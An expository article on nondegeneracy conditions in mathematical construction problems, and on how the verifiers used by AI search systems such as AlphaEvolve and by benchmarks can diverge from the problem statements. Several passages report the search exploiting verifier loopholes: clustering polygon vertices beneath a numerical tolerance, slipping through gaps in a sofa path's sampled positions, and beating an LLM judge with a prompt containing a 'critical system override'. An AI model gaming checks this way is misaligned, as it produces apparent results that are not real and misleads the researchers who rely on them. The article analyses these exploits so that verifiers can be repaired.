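# Stating Nondegeneracy Conditions in a Mathematical Problem or Enforcing Them Only in the Checking Code

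## Nondegeneracy conditions, problem statements and verifiers

A construction problem in mathematics asks for an object, such as a set of points, a packing of circles, a matrix or a graph. For many such problems, a computer can quickly check whether a proposed object has the required properties. AI researchers like these problems because a system can propose thousands of candidates and find out at once which ones work. But the problem is then specified twice, once in the problem statement, which is the mathematical text that defines what counts as a solution, and once in the verifier, which is the program that accepts, rejects or scores a submitted object.

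A nondegeneracy condition rules out collapsed or trivial objects, such as points that coincide or squares of side zero. Mathematicians often leave these conditions unstated, and readers understand that "take a triangle" excludes three points on a line. A program checks only the conditions it is given, so somebody has to write them into the problem statement, the verifier, or both. The choice affects whether a search can succeed with a degenerate solution and what a published record means.

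### Four kinds of condition

- Distinctness: the points (or numbers, or sets) must differ from one another. Suppose the task is to place 16 points in the plane so that the ratio of the largest to the smallest distance between them is as low as possible. Pile all 16 on the corners of an equilateral triangle, ignore the pairs at distance zero, and the ratio is 1, which no real arrangement of more than three points in the plane can reach.
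- Positive size: nobody can cut a square into exactly five smaller squares. Cut it into four quarters, throw in a fifth square of side zero, and the count comes out right.
- General position: the absence of special coincidences among points. Which coincidences the poser bars must stand in the text each time. If the task is to find many points in the plane at whole-number distances from each other, the points 1, 2, 3 and so on along a line will do. Barring three on a line is not enough either, because a circle can hold as many such points as one likes, so a poser who wants something hard has to bar four on a circle too.
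- Nonzero scale factor: suppose the task is to find a scaled and shifted copy of some pattern inside a given set. With scale factor zero the pattern shrinks to a single point, and every non-empty set contains one of those.

Some problems don't need a written nondegeneracy condition, because the quantity to optimise already gives degenerate configurations a bad score. *AlphaEvolve* (Novikov, Vũ et al., 2025), the white paper on Google DeepMind's search system of that name, includes the Heilbronn problem for triangles, where the goal is to place n points in a triangle of area 1 so that the smallest triangle they form is as large as possible. Three points on a line form a triangle of area zero, the worst possible score, so the one-sentence statement can safely omit a general-position condition. The white paper states the distance-ratio problem just as briefly, but there the score doesn't handle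 every degenerate case. If some but not all of the points coincide, the smallest distance is zero and the ratio is infinite, which is a bad score. If all of them coincide, the ratio is 0/0, and the result depends on how the code handles the division.

Too many nondegeneracy conditions can also rule out every object. Any theorem about objects that satisfy them all is then vacuous, meaning that it is true because no such objects exist.

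### Intended, stated and accepted objects

A problem with a verifier involves three sets of objects. The intended objects are the ones the poser had in mind, the stated objects are those that satisfy the text read literally, and the accepted objects are those the verifier passes. Ideally, the three sets are the same.

Let S be the set of objects the statement allows and A the set the verifier accepts. The verifier is looser than the statement if A is not contained in S, meaning that it accepts some object the statement excludes. It is stricter if S is not contained in A, meaning that it rejects some object the statement allows. A verifier can be both. Suppose the whole-number-distance problem states "no three on a line", but the verifier omits the collinearity test and, to save time, admits only coordinates below 1,000. It can then accept a set of points on a line and reject a valid configuration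 whose coordinates are too large.

If a nondegeneracy condition is in the problem statement but missing from the code, the verifier is looser than the statement. If the code enforces a condition that the statement omits, the verifier is stricter, and the solver faces a hidden condition. If the condition is missing from both, the statement and code agree but neither captures what the poser intended, so comparing them cannot reveal the omission.

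Some mismatches come from arithmetic. Computers round most real numbers, so a verifier usually has a tolerance, the numerical error within which it treats two quantities as equal. Programmers also add numerical guards, which are checks needed because of rounding error or limited computing resources rather than the mathematics (the limit of 1,000 above is one). Together AI's *EinsteinArena* (2026), the company's account of a platform where AI agents work on open problems in public, describes a serious case. In April 2026 an agent submitted a promising packing of spheres in 11 dimensions in which the spheres overlapped very slightly. The company had to improve its verifier overnight because checking the packing required more precision than standard floating-point arithmetic offers. Agents then reduced the measured overlap from about 10⁻¹³ to 10⁻⁵⁰, and finally moved the coordinates to exact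 integers.

### How the checking works

AlphaEvolve keeps a database of programs and improves them by mutation and selection. The user writes a Python function called `evaluate`, which runs a candidate program and returns one or more numbers, with higher numbers better by convention. In each round, the system puts some programs from the database into a prompt with their scores, and a language model proposes an edit. The system applies the edit, runs `evaluate` on the result and stores the new program with its score. For mathematical problems, `evaluate` is usually very simple. In a search for large graphs with some property, for example, it gets a graph from the program, checks the property and returns the graph's size. In *Mathematical Exploration and Discovery at Scale* (2025), Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues tried AlphaEvolve on 67 problems. They mostly evolved programs that themselves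 search for a construction within a time limit, so that one compute-heavy call to the model can start a lightweight search through millions of objects. Google Cloud's *Evaluator implementation patterns* recommends a score such as −10,000 for programs that fail basic validation. For constraints on the solution, even hard ones, it recommends graded penalties, because a plain pass or fail gives the search little guidance. Under such a scheme, a collapsed object only loses points, and only if the evaluator includes a penalty for collapse.

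Benchmarks with custom verifiers don't need a fixed answer key. *MATHCONSTRUCT* (Balunović, Dekoninck and colleagues, 2025) encodes 126 problems from mathematics competitions, each as a text with parameters, values for those parameters, and a verification function that returns 1 or 0. One problem is to find an n × n matrix of rank at most 3 with zeros on the main diagonal and positive real numbers everywhere else. The matrix with entries (i − j)² works. Many other matrices do too, so the function checks the dimensions, diagonal, signs and rank instead of comparing the answer with a stored one. Both the text and the code require the off-diagonal entries to be positive. This is the nondegeneracy condition, since without it the zero matrix would pass.

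That benchmark's formal definition of a valid solution is a bit odd, though: it is any object for which the verification function returns 1. Taken literally, this means that a bug in the verifier changes the problem instead of causing an answer to be misjudged. In practice, Balunović and colleagues guarded against bugs by writing unit tests for every verification function and having at least one other team member review each problem.

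Lean is a proof assistant, a language for writing definitions, theorems and proofs precisely enough for a machine to check them. The user writes a formal statement and a proof, and a small trusted core of the software, the kernel, checks that each step follows by the rules of the logic. A proof that passes establishes the statement exactly as written in the file, which may not be the statement the user meant. This check needs no test objects or tolerance. Georgiev and colleagues used it on a construction that AlphaEvolve had found for the finite-field Kakeya problem, where the aim is a small set containing a line in every direction. Deep Think, a reasoning system, produced a proof in ordinary mathematical language, and a second system, AlphaProof, translated it into Lean for the three-dimensional case. The four-dimensional proof involved elliptic curves and was too hard for AlphaProof, so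 the mathematicians checked it by hand.

Where a condition is useful, in the problem statement or in the verifier, depends on who sees it. AlphaEvolve selects programs by score, so a program that violates a stated condition but still scores well will survive. The language model may well have read the condition, since the user can add the problem text, equations or code to the prompt. In MathConstruct the model, much like a human contestant, gets the text but never the verification function, so it could lose marks for violating a hidden condition it had no way of knowing. Together AI deliberately lets agents read both the statement and the verifier, so that they optimise against the check that counts. A journal reader usually has only the text. Novikov and colleagues published their verification code, but in a separate notebook, while the appendix describes problems like the distance ratio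 in a sentence or two.

### A small example: sets and lists

The kissing number in dimension d is the largest number of unit spheres that can touch a central unit sphere without overlapping each other. In the plane it is six, as anyone can check with coins. In 11 dimensions nobody knows it. Novikov and colleagues raised the lower bound from 592 to 593 (agents on Together AI's platform have since reached 604), and they did it by way of a criterion about points. Let C be a set of points in d-dimensional space that does not contain the origin, and suppose that

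min { ‖x − y‖ : x ≠ y ∈ C } ≥ max { ‖x‖ : x ∈ C }.

Then the kissing number is at least |C|, the size of C. Any two points of C form a triangle with the origin, and by the inequality the side between them is at least as long as the other two sides, so the angle at the origin is at least 60 degrees. If we move each point along its ray from the origin to distance 2, the unit spheres centred at the new points touch the central sphere and do not overlap.

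This criterion has two nondegeneracy conditions. The first, that the origin is not in C, is explicit. Without it, the six corners of a regular hexagon together with its centre would pass, since the smallest distance and the greatest length are both 1, and the kissing number of the plane would come out as seven. The second is implied by the word "set". A set has no repeated elements, so "x ≠ y" excludes only the pairing of a point with itself, and |C| counts each point once. A Python list, however, can contain the same point more than once, and its length counts every copy.

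Here are two short verifiers for the criterion, neither taken from the white paper's notebook. The function `d2` gives the squared distance between two points, and `n2` gives a point's squared distance from the origin. The arithmetic is exact when the coordinates are whole numbers, as they are for AlphaEvolve's 593 points.

```python
def all_pairs(points):
    gap = min(d2(points[i], points[j])
              for i in range(len(points)) for j in range(i))
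    return len(points) if gap >= max(map(n2, points)) else 0

def skip_equal(points):
    gap = min(d2(p, q) for p in points for q in points if p != q)
    return len(points) if gap >= max(map(n2, points)) else 0
```

For the points (1, 0), (0, 1), (−1, 0) and (0, −1), the smallest squared distance is 2 and the greatest squared length is 1, so `all_pairs` and `skip_equal` both return 4, a correct but weak lower bound. If each point is listed twice, `all_pairs` compares a point with its copy, gets a distance of 0, and rejects the list. `skip_equal` ignores the copies, still gets 2, and returns 8, which is two more coins than fit. If each point is listed a hundred times, `skip_equal` returns 400.

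This bug is annoying because `skip_equal` looks like the more faithful transcription. Its `if p != q` matches the criterion's "x ≠ y" symbol for symbol. The bug comes from `len`, which counts list entries, while |C| counts distinct elements. Replacing `len(points)` with `len(set(points))` fixes it, and the doubled list then scores 4.

`all_pairs` is also faulty, because it has no test for the origin. On a line, where the kissing number is 2, it returns 3 for the points −1, 0 and 1. In the white paper, the sentence just before the criterion uses a strict inequality, with the greatest length strictly smaller than the smallest distance. This would exclude the origin, since the distance from the origin to any other point in the list is at most the greatest length. But it would also exclude the hexagon, the best arrangement in the plane, whatever the lengths, because six coins around a coin sit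 at exactly 60 degrees to their neighbours. AlphaEvolve's 593 points satisfy the strict version, so that result is unaffected. With a strict inequality, `skip_equal` would be looser than the criterion in accepting the doubled square and stricter in rejecting the hexagon.

For the search itself, Georgiev and colleagues describe a score that also rules out repeats. They fixed the number of vectors in advance, centred a unit sphere at distance 2 from the origin in the direction of each, and gave every pair of centres at a distance d below 2 a penalty of 2 − d. Two copies of the same vector incur a penalty of 2, the maximum for a pair. Because they wanted a total below roughly 10⁻²⁰ before turning an approximate configuration into an exact one, no list with a repeat could qualify. The score therefore enforces distinctness without stating it as a rule, while the criterion conveys the same requirement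 through the word "set". Does a condition like this belong in the statement, in the verifier, or in both?

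## When the verifier accepts degenerate objects

A program can catch repeated points by comparing each point with the others. Points that differ by a millionth are harder to deal with, because they pass any test for distinctness. If the verifier allows for rounding error when it checks equalities, a search can gain nearly as much from such points as from repeated ones. AlphaEvolve did this on an old question about convex polygons.

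### Erdős's polygon question

Paul Erdős asked whether every convex polygon has a vertex with no four other vertices equidistant from it. A counterexample is a convex polygon in which every vertex has four others equidistant from it, though that distance may differ from one vertex to the next.

Erdős originally conjectured this with three vertices instead of four, but Ludwig Danzer disproved it by finding a convex polygon with nine vertices, each of which has three others equidistant from it. In Danzer's polygon the distance depends on the vertex. Fishburn and Reeds, in *Unit Distances Between Vertices of a Convex Polygon* (1992), found one with 20 vertices in which the distance is always 1. Its vertices form two groups on opposite sides of a line, and each vertex is at distance 1 from three vertices of the other group. No polygon of this type has fewer than 20 vertices.

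The question for four equidistant vertices was still open in January 2026, and there is a $100 prize for settling it. In *On some problems of elementary and combinatorial geometry*, submitted in 1973, Erdős credited Danzer with showing that for every k there is a convex polygon in which each vertex has k others equidistant from it, in an example "not yet published". The k = 4 case of that result would have settled the question decades ago. According to *Problem #97*, an online entry on the question, Erdős was presumably mistaken.

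The word "convex" matters because without it the answer is no. Four unit vectors in generic directions have 16 distinct subset sums, including the empty sum. Each of these points is at distance exactly 1 from the four others obtained by adding or removing one vector. Joined in an order that avoids crossings, the points are the vertices of a non-convex polygon. A verifier that doesn't test convexity would therefore accept a wrong answer even if its arithmetic were exact.

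### The first verifier

A counterexample would be a finite list of points, so the question looks ideal for a search. Georgiev and colleagues used AlphaEvolve to look for one. Their first verifier treated distances as equal if they agreed to within a small numerical tolerance. AlphaEvolve quickly placed many of the points in almost the same place, so the distances differed by less than the tolerance.

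It isn't obvious that this works, for two reasons. The polygon still has to be convex, and if two vertices are a millionth apart, their distances from a third vertex can easily differ by a millionth, which is far too much for a tolerance of, say, 10⁻¹⁰. The polygon below avoids both problems. It was constructed as an illustration and is not one of AlphaEvolve's.

Start with an equilateral triangle ABC of side 1 and list each corner four times. Every entry in this list of 12 points has eight others at distance exactly 1, but a distinctness test rejects it. Now pull the copies apart, so that the four points at each corner are a small distance s from their neighbours. The direction of the pull is what matters:

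- Put the four points near B on the circle of radius 1 centred at A.
- Put the four points near C on the circle of radius 1 centred at B.
- Put the four points near A on the circle of radius 1 centred at C.

All four points near B are now at distance exactly 1 from the corner A. The polygon's vertices near A are slightly off that corner, so their distances to the four points near B are not quite equal. To find out how unequal they are, let a be the offset of a vertex near A along its circle, and b the offset of a vertex near B along its own, both measured anticlockwise. The offsets take the values −1.5s, −0.5s, 0.5s and 1.5s. Up to terms of order s³, the distance between the two vertices is

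1 − (√3/2)a − a²/8 + ab/2.

For a given vertex near A, the offset a is fixed, so the four distances differ only in the last term. Since |a| is at most 1.5s and b varies over a range of 3s, they differ by at most 1.5s × 3s / 2 = 2.25s². By the triangle's symmetry, the same bound holds for the distances from each vertex near B to the four points near C, and from each vertex near C to the four points near A.

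A numerical check agrees with this. With s = 0.01, the distances from the vertex with a = 0.015 to the four points near B are 0.986871, 0.986944, 0.987019 and 0.987096. The largest and smallest differ by 0.000225, which is 2.25s². The following program measures the largest difference over all 12 vertices.

```python
from cmath import exp, pi

def spread(s):
    t = [-1.5*s, -0.5*s, 0.5*s, 1.5*s]
    A, B, C = 0, 1, exp(1j*pi/3)
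    near_B = [A + exp(1j*u) for u in t]
    near_C = [B + exp(1j*(2*pi/3 + u)) for u in t]
    near_A = [C + exp(1j*(4*pi/3 + u)) for u in t]
    worst = 0
    for here, there in ((near_A, near_B), (near_B, near_C), (near_C, near_A)):
        for p in here:
            d = [abs(p - q) for q in there]
            worst = max(worst, max(d) - min(d))
    return worst
```

For s = 10⁻⁶ the difference is about 2.25 × 10⁻¹², so the polygon passes a check with a tolerance of 10⁻¹⁰, which is more than 40 times larger.

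The polygon is also strictly convex. As we walk around it, we turn left at every vertex. At the two outer vertices of each cluster the turns are about 90 and 30 degrees, and at the two inner ones they are s radians. A turn of a millionth of a radian is small but still makes a corner, and double-precision arithmetic is accurate enough to detect it.

This polygon has distinct vertices and sides of positive length, and it is convex, so it meets every nondegeneracy condition in the problem statement. It fails only the main requirement, but by a wide margin, since no vertex has more than two others at exactly the same distance from it. The verifier is looser than the statement because of how it tests equality, and adding a test for distinct points would not fix that.

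A smaller tolerance doesn't help much either. The difference between the distances shrinks with the square of s, so if the tolerance is 100 times smaller, the search only has to squeeze the clusters by a factor of 10. Even with a tolerance of 10⁻¹⁵, close to the limit of double precision, the distances would pass as equal at a spacing of 2 × 10⁻⁸, and the points would still be distinct in floating point. A check in exact arithmetic would reject the polygon at any spacing.

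### The repaired score

Georgiev and colleagues replaced the pass-or-fail comparison with a score that takes the polygon's shortest side into account. It works as follows:

1. Rescale the polygon so that its diameter, the largest distance between two vertices, is 1.
2. For each vertex, sort the distances to all the others and pick the four consecutive ones with the smallest total gap between them.
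3. Call these d₁, d₂, d₃ and d₄ and their mean d. The vertex's "equidistance error" is the largest of the eight ratios d/dᵢ and dᵢ/d.
4. Divide this error by the square of the polygon's shortest side.
5. Take the minimum over all vertices as the score of the polygon.

The rescaling prevents a second trick, moving points very far apart. Without it, a search could enlarge the 12-vertex polygon a million times, which would put neighbouring vertices a comfortable distance of 1 apart without changing the ratios.

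The division removes the reward for squeezing. In the example, the distances differ by an amount proportional to s², so halving the spacing cuts the error by a factor of four. It also cuts the squared shortest side by a factor of four, so the quotient stays the same. Dividing by the shortest side itself would not be enough, because the quotient would still shrink in proportion to s.

However, the printed formula cannot be quite right. If all four distances are equal, each ratio is 1, so the error is 1 rather than 0. Dividing by the square of the shortest side then gives a number that depends only on that side's length. Georgiev and colleagues did not change the formula between the first version of the paper, dated 3 November 2025, and the revision of 22 December.

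This would matter a lot if someone copied the formula into a program that searches for low scores. A regular polygon with 20 vertices and diameter 1 has sides of about 0.156 and an error of about 1.019, so it scores 41.7. A true counterexample with 20 vertices would have an error of exactly 1, but it would need a shortest side of at least 0.155 to score below 41.7. Unless the counterexample's sides were all nearly equal, the program would return the regular polygon instead, which doesn't help answer Erdős's question.

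Subtracting 1 from the error fixes this. A true counterexample then scores 0 however short its sides are, and clustering the vertices no longer gives an advantage. For small s, the worst vertices of the clustered 12-vertex polygon score about 0.94, whether the spacing is a thousandth or a millionth. (This is slightly lower than the bound of 2.25s² might suggest, because each vertex also has one vertex of the third cluster at nearly the same distance, and the score is computed from the tightest four of the five.) The regular 12-vertex polygon scores about 0.86, so a search would do better by leaving the points spread out.

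The formula also has a sign problem. A counterexample needs a small error at every vertex, so the score should depend on the vertex with the largest error, but the minimum of the errors comes from the vertex with the smallest. The description makes sense if each vertex's score is minus its error, because the minimum then comes from the worst vertex and higher scores are better, as is usual in AlphaEvolve. Most likely the code was fine and the paper describes it loosely. Google DeepMind's *Mathematical Problem Repository for AlphaEvolve* (2025) has notebooks with the prompt and verification code for many of the paper's problems, though not all. Where there is a notebook, copying its code is safer than copying the formula in the paper.

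Erdős's question has no penalty for short sides and allows a polygon with a side of 10⁻⁶. With the two corrections, the penalty is still compatible with the question, because it changes the scores of the failures and leaves every exact counterexample at 0. A rule that rejected all sides below 0.01 would also have stopped the clusters, but it could have rejected a genuine counterexample too. The calculation above covers only one family of clustered polygons, so it doesn't rule out another family whose error shrinks faster than the square of its shortest side, which the penalty might not stop.

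With the new score, AlphaEvolve found polygons in which every vertex has at least three others equidistant from it, as Danzer had done by hand. It did not find one in which every vertex has four. This suggests that the answer to Erdős's question is yes, but only weakly, because AlphaEvolve sometimes fails to find known constructions.

### The moving sofa

The polygon was one of several cases. Georgiev and colleagues report a "cheating phenomenon" in their experiments, in which AlphaEvolve found loopholes in the set-up instead of genuine solutions. Some loopholes arose when a condition had to hold everywhere, such as the positivity of a function, but the verifier tested it only at certain points. For example, cos(20πx) equals 1 at every multiple of 0.1 and −1 halfway between them, so a verifier that tests only multiples of 0.1 would accept it as positive.

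The moving sofa problem has the same difficulty with time in place of x. It asks for the largest area of a connected flat shape that can move around a right-angled corner in a corridor of width 1. Joseph Gerver found a shape with an area of about 2.2195, and Jineon Baek recently proved that this is the maximum. Georgiev and colleagues had AlphaEvolve propose a path (a sequence of translations and rotations) instead of a shape. Their program started with a sofa that filled the corridor and removed every point that left the corridor anywhere along the path. What remained was the largest sofa that could follow that path.

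The problem statement requires the sofa to move continuously, but AlphaEvolve represents the sofa's path as a finite list of positions. Suppose the verifier checks only those positions, and there are just two. In the first, a plank 1 unit wide and 100 units long lies in one arm of the corridor. In the second, it lies in the other arm, turned by 90 degrees. The plank fits both times, so the verifier accepts it as a sofa of area 100. Adding positions reduces the error, but a search can still gain area by letting a bit of the sofa pass through the corner of the wall between one position and the next.

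The team dealt with this by counting only the parts of the sofa that they could prove stay inside the corridor at all times. If no point of the sofa travels more than 0.001 between two listed positions, then a point at least 0.001 from every wall at each listed position cannot have crossed a wall in between. For a three-dimensional version, in which the corridor turns twice in different planes, the team represented the sofa as a cloud of points, smoothed the path until each step was very small, and checked rigorously which points stayed inside for the whole journey. They had considered standard software for intersecting solid shapes, but it was too slow and built up errors that were hard to control.

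This verifier makes mistakes too, but only in one direction. It may discard a point that never touches a wall, so the sofa it reports can be too small but never too large. For this problem, the reported size is still a valid lower bound on the size of the best possible sofa, because the actual sofa fits through the corridor and is at least that large. The underestimate was small in practice. AlphaEvolve's three-dimensional sofa has a proven volume of at least 1.81, and the team estimates the true volume at 1.84. Even the proven volume exceeds the team's figures of about 1.74 and 1.77 for the two best earlier candidates. In the plane, AlphaEvolve came within 0.02% of Gerver's area.

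### Numbers that match and closed forms

When the answer to a problem is a formula, a degenerate answer is one that doesn't explain anything. *Measuring Progress in Reasoning Toward Mathematical Discovery with Automatic Verification* (2026) introduces HorizonMath, a benchmark of more than 100 mostly unsolved problems from mathematics, physics and computer science. For some of them, the answer is a closed form, roughly an exact expression built from standard functions and constants. The verifier can compare the value of a proposed expression with a high-precision reference value, so the closed form doesn't have to be known in advance.

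A solved problem shows what such a comparison can miss. Euler proved that the sum 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + 1/16 + … equals π²/6, which is 1.64493406684822643647 to 20 decimal places. Someone who knew only these digits could submit the fraction 164493406684822643647/10²⁰, which is an exact expression and agrees with the reference value to all 20 places. They could also submit the infinite sum itself, which agrees to any number of places but only restates the question. Adding digits to the reference value would not rule out either answer, because the fraction can be extended to match and the sum is correct.

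The condition "closed form" restricts how an answer is written, but the numerical comparison checks only its value, so a verifier that enforces the condition must also examine the expression. HorizonMath uses its own definition of a closed form, and its automatic checks filter out many inadmissible answers as well as incorrect ones. The definition also excludes simplifications that fall short of a closed form but that physicists often find useful. The benchmark's developers suggest accepting some of these in future.

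The verifier can allow only a fixed list of functions and constants in an expression. This stops the infinite sum, but the fraction still passes unless the verifier also limits the size of the integers. Asking a language model whether the expression is a genuine closed form is more flexible, but a search can exploit a language model too. In one of the AlphaEvolve experiments, a cheap language model answered questions in logic puzzles, and AlphaEvolve reached a perfect score with a prompt that contained a "critical system override" and an order to tell the truth. Anyone who uses a language model to judge closed forms should at least give it only the expression, without any accompanying text from the solver.

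An expression can pass both checks and still be wrong. For example, there are about 10³⁰ ways to multiply each of the six numbers 1, √2, √3, ln 2, e and π by a whole number between −50,000 and 50,000 and add the results. The totals all lie between roughly −535,000 and 535,000, so by a rough count, thousands of them should agree with any given small number to 20 decimal places. Almost all of these matches are coincidences, even though the expressions contain only standard constants and integers of modest size. *Measuring Progress in Reasoning Toward Mathematical Discovery with Automatic Verification* accordingly treats a numerical match as a strong conjecture until someone proves it. A short expression such as π²/6 deserves more confidence than one with six five-digit coefficients, because far fewer short expressions could have matched by accident.

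## When the verifier enforces conditions the statement lacks

The obvious way to exclude points that nearly coincide is to require a minimum distance between them. "Distinct" means a distance greater than 0, but a programmer worried about rounding will write "at least 10⁻⁶" instead. This stops the clusters, but it also rejects two points 10⁻⁷ apart, which are mathematically distinct, so the minimum distance is a hidden condition.

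Checking code can change any strict inequality in the same way. "Positive" becomes "at least 0.001", and "not on a line" becomes "forming a triangle of at least a certain area". Rounded arithmetic can't reliably distinguish a tiny positive number from zero, so the programmer has to set a threshold above zero. Whether this matters depends on which cases fall below the threshold.

### The happy ending problem

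In 1933 Esther Klein showed that among any five points in the plane, no three on a line, there are four that form a convex quadrilateral. Erdős and George Szekeres studied the general question in 1935, and Erdős later called it the happy ending problem because Klein and Szekeres married. Let N(k) be the smallest number such that every set of N(k) points in general position contains the corners of a convex k-gon. General position here means that no three points lie on a line, though four may lie on a circle.

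The known values are N(4) = 5, N(5) = 9 and N(6) = 17. They all fit the formula 2ᵏ⁻² + 1, and Erdős and Szekeres found a construction showing that N(k) is never smaller than that. For k = 7 the formula gives 33, but nobody has proved that 33 points are always enough. Without the nondegeneracy condition, no number of points would be enough, because they could all lie on a line and form no convex polygon.

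Georgiev and colleagues had AlphaEvolve look for 2ᵏ⁻² + 1 points without a convex k-gon, for k up to 8. The loss was the number of convex k-gons among the points. The score was minus infinity if two points were too close together or three formed a triangle with too small an area. The team added this guard to avoid collinear triples and floating-point problems. The paper doesn't give either threshold.

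For every k up to 8, AlphaEvolve found 2ᵏ⁻² points with no convex k-gon, which matches the known lower bound. With one more point, it always found a set with a single convex k-gon, but never a set with none. For k up to 6, the known values of N(k) imply that one is the minimum. For k = 7 and k = 8, with 33 and 65 points, a set with none may exist. Could the guard have kept AlphaEvolve from finding it?

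### What an area threshold excludes

If the points can go anywhere in the plane, any set in general position can pass the threshold by being scaled up. Scaling by a factor of 1,000 multiplies every triangle's area by a million, but it also multiplies the rounding error in the computed areas by a million, so the threshold no longer protects against that error. A useful threshold needs a bounded region, such as a square of side 1.

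Even in a bounded region, rejecting a set does no harm if an equivalent one passes. Two sets are equivalent here if they have the same order type. *Smoothed Analysis of Order Types* (van der Hoog, Miltzow and van Schaik, 2019) defines the order type of a numbered set of points as the record of whether each triple runs clockwise, runs anticlockwise or lies on a line. If two sets have the same order type, the same numbered points form convex polygons in both. For example, a triangle of area 10⁻¹² would fail most guards, but it has the same order type as a large triangle with the same orientation. The guard only matters for order types that no passing set in the square has.

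To see which these are, let M be the smallest number such that the order type can be drawn with whole-number coordinates from 0 to M. Let ε be the smallest area that the guard allows. (The distance test is left aside here.)

- If M is small, the order type gets through. A triangle with whole-number corners has an area of at least 1/2 unless it is flat. Shrink the drawing to fit the unit square, and every area is still at least 1/(2M²).
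- If M is very large, the order type cannot get through. Suppose it had a drawing in the unit square with every area at least ε. Move each point to the nearest point of a fine grid with spacing w. This changes each triangle's signed area by at most 1.5w, so if w is less than ε/1.5, no triangle flips over or goes flat. The order type would then fit on a grid with M only slightly above 1.5/ε.

With ε = 10⁻¹⁰, every order type in general position with M up to 70,000 has an acceptable drawing, and none with M above about 15 billion does. Between those values, whether an acceptable drawing exists depends on the order type.

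Some order types do need coordinates that large. Goodman, Pollack and Sturmfels studied how widely a configuration has to spread in a 1989 conference paper and in *The intrinsic spread of a configuration in R^d* (1990). As van der Hoog and colleagues summarise their results, there is a constant c such that for every n some set of n points needs M to be at least 2^(2^(cn)). For sets in general position there is also an upper bound of the same form, with a larger constant. The number of digits in the coordinates can therefore grow exponentially with the number of points.

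Such numbers arise because one can do arithmetic with a straightedge. If points on a line represent 0, 1 and x, a few extra points and lines determine the point for x². Repeated squaring from 2 gives 4, 16, 256 and so on. After ten squarings the number is too large for a standard floating-point variable, although each squaring adds only a few points. This configuration has many collinear triples, but Goodman and colleagues modified one into general position while keeping it rigid enough to need huge coordinates. So whatever threshold the programmer picks, some order types in general position have no acceptable drawing in the unit square.

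This is the worst case, however, and M is much smaller for typical sets. For n random points in a square, two groups have independently shown that M is very likely to be at most about n³ (strictly, n to a power slightly above 3). Van der Hoog and colleagues extended this to any set of points perturbed slightly at random. If each point moves by up to δ, M is very likely to be at most about n³/δ. Scheucher (2020), in *Many Order Types on Integer Grids of Polynomial Size*, proved that at least n^(4n+o(n)) order types fit on grids of polynomial size in n, which is essentially as many as possible. The o(n) in the exponent can hide a large factor, though, so this doesn't mean that most order types fit.

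Typical sets are of little help in an extremal problem, where the goal is to find an exceptional one. A problem related to the happy ending problem concerns convex polygons with no other point of the set inside. Horton found arbitrarily large sets in general position that contain no such 7-gon. Barba, Duque and colleagues (2015), in *Drawing the Horton Set in an Integer Grid of Minimum Size*, drew the Horton set of n points with coordinates of absolute value at most ½n^(½ log(n/2)). With logarithms to base 2, this bound is about 16,000 for 64 points and 18 trillion for 1,024. It grows far more slowly than a double exponential but faster than every polynomial. They also proved a lower bound for any drawing with the same order type.

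The best known sets for the happy ending problem itself need less room. *Point Sets with Small Integer Coordinates and with Small Convex Polygons* (2016) proves that n points of the Erdős–Szekeres construction fit on a grid of size O(n² log³ n), refuting a conjecture that the construction could not be carried out with small integer coordinates. AlphaEvolve also found sets of 2ᵏ⁻² points without a convex k-gon that passed the guard, so the thresholds were not too strict for the record sets. A counterexample with 33 points might be much more rigid, but the guard is probably not why the search found none. Double-precision coordinates could not have represented an extremely rigid set accurately anyway.

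### Points on a lattice

Whole-number coordinates also offer a way to avoid thresholds. Python's integers can be as long as memory allows, so a program can test for collinear triples exactly:

```python
from itertools import combinations

def general_position(points):      # whole-number coordinates only
    return all((q[0]-p[0])*(r[1]-p[1]) != (q[1]-p[1])*(r[0]-p[0])
               for p, q, r in combinations(points, 3))
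```

When there are three or more points, this test also catches repeated points. With 65 points it checks 43,680 triples, which takes a fraction of a second if the numbers aren't too long.

The restriction to whole numbers is a hidden condition, but it is harmless for the happy ending problem. If no three points are on a line, a small enough nudge doesn't change the order type, so we can nudge every coordinate to a fraction and multiply them all by a common denominator to get whole numbers. A search could use ordinary floating-point numbers and round its best sets to a fine grid for the final check.

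For problems about points that do lie on a line, the same restriction can exclude solutions. The Szemerédi–Trotter problem is to find the maximum number of incidences between n points and m lines, where an incidence is a point lying on one of the lines. Up to constant factors, this maximum is known to grow like n^(2/3)m^(2/3) + n + m. A point that misses a line by 10⁻³⁰ does not count, so a floating-point test is unreliable. Georgiev and colleagues therefore restricted the points to whole-number coordinates and the lines to rational slopes and intercepts.

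They note that this loses generality, because some configurations of points and lines cannot be realised on the integer lattice. A famous example by Micha Perles has nine points and nine lines taken from a regular pentagon, and the golden ratio is built into it. *Subquadratic Encodings for Point Configurations* (2018) cites it as a configuration whose collinear triples force at least one coordinate to be irrational. Moving the points slightly to avoid this would break the collinearities. The rule about slopes excludes vertical lines but loses no generality, because slanting the whole picture slightly leaves no line vertical and doesn't change any incidences.

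Restricted to the integer lattice, AlphaEvolve readily found one of the main known constructions, a rectangular grid of points with lines chosen greedily to pass through as many of them as possible. Such grids achieve the best possible growth rate, so the restriction can reduce the number of incidences by at most a constant factor. The restriction matters more for the inverse problem, which asks what all the near-optimal configurations look like. The known configurations all come from grids in various number fields, and a search on the integer lattice can't represent the irrational ones directly.

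A programmer can relax an area threshold by making ε smaller, but refining the lattice will never admit Perles's configuration. The verifier would need a different kind of number, such as a + b√5 with a and b rational. Exact arithmetic with these numbers would admit this configuration but still exclude those that need other irrationals. A verifier can also limit where things happen, as when Georgiev and colleagues required touching cylinders to meet inside a box.

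### Two problems withdrawn from a benchmark

A search team can change its verifier when it suspects a problem, but in a benchmark a hidden condition directly affects the scores. FrontierMath: Open Problems is the research organisation Epoch AI's collection of unsolved problems, each with a custom verifier. According to the change log in Epoch AI's *FrontierMath*, the organisation withdrew two of the problems on 31 July 2026 because their verifiers "would not detect correct solutions with high enough fidelity". It gave no technical details, but the published statements and prompts show some ways correct answers could have failed.

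The first problem is from algebraic geometry. The mathematical write-up, Epoch AI's *KLT del Pezzo Surface in Characteristic 3*, asks for a surface of a certain kind with more than seven singular points. (Characteristic 3 means that the equations use arithmetic in which 1 + 1 + 1 = 0.) Any explicit surface will do. But the prompt, in Epoch AI's *Surface with a High Number of Singularities*, accepts only surfaces built by one of three methods:

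- Method A starts from a smooth surface and glues together points that a symmetry swaps.
- Method B writes the surface as one or two equations in a weighted projective space.
- Method C starts from a simple surface, blows up points on it and contracts chains of curves.

On 27 June, about a month before the withdrawal, Epoch AI noted that the verifier needed to be modified before it could handle Method C, the method mathematicians had used to build the known surface with seven singular points.

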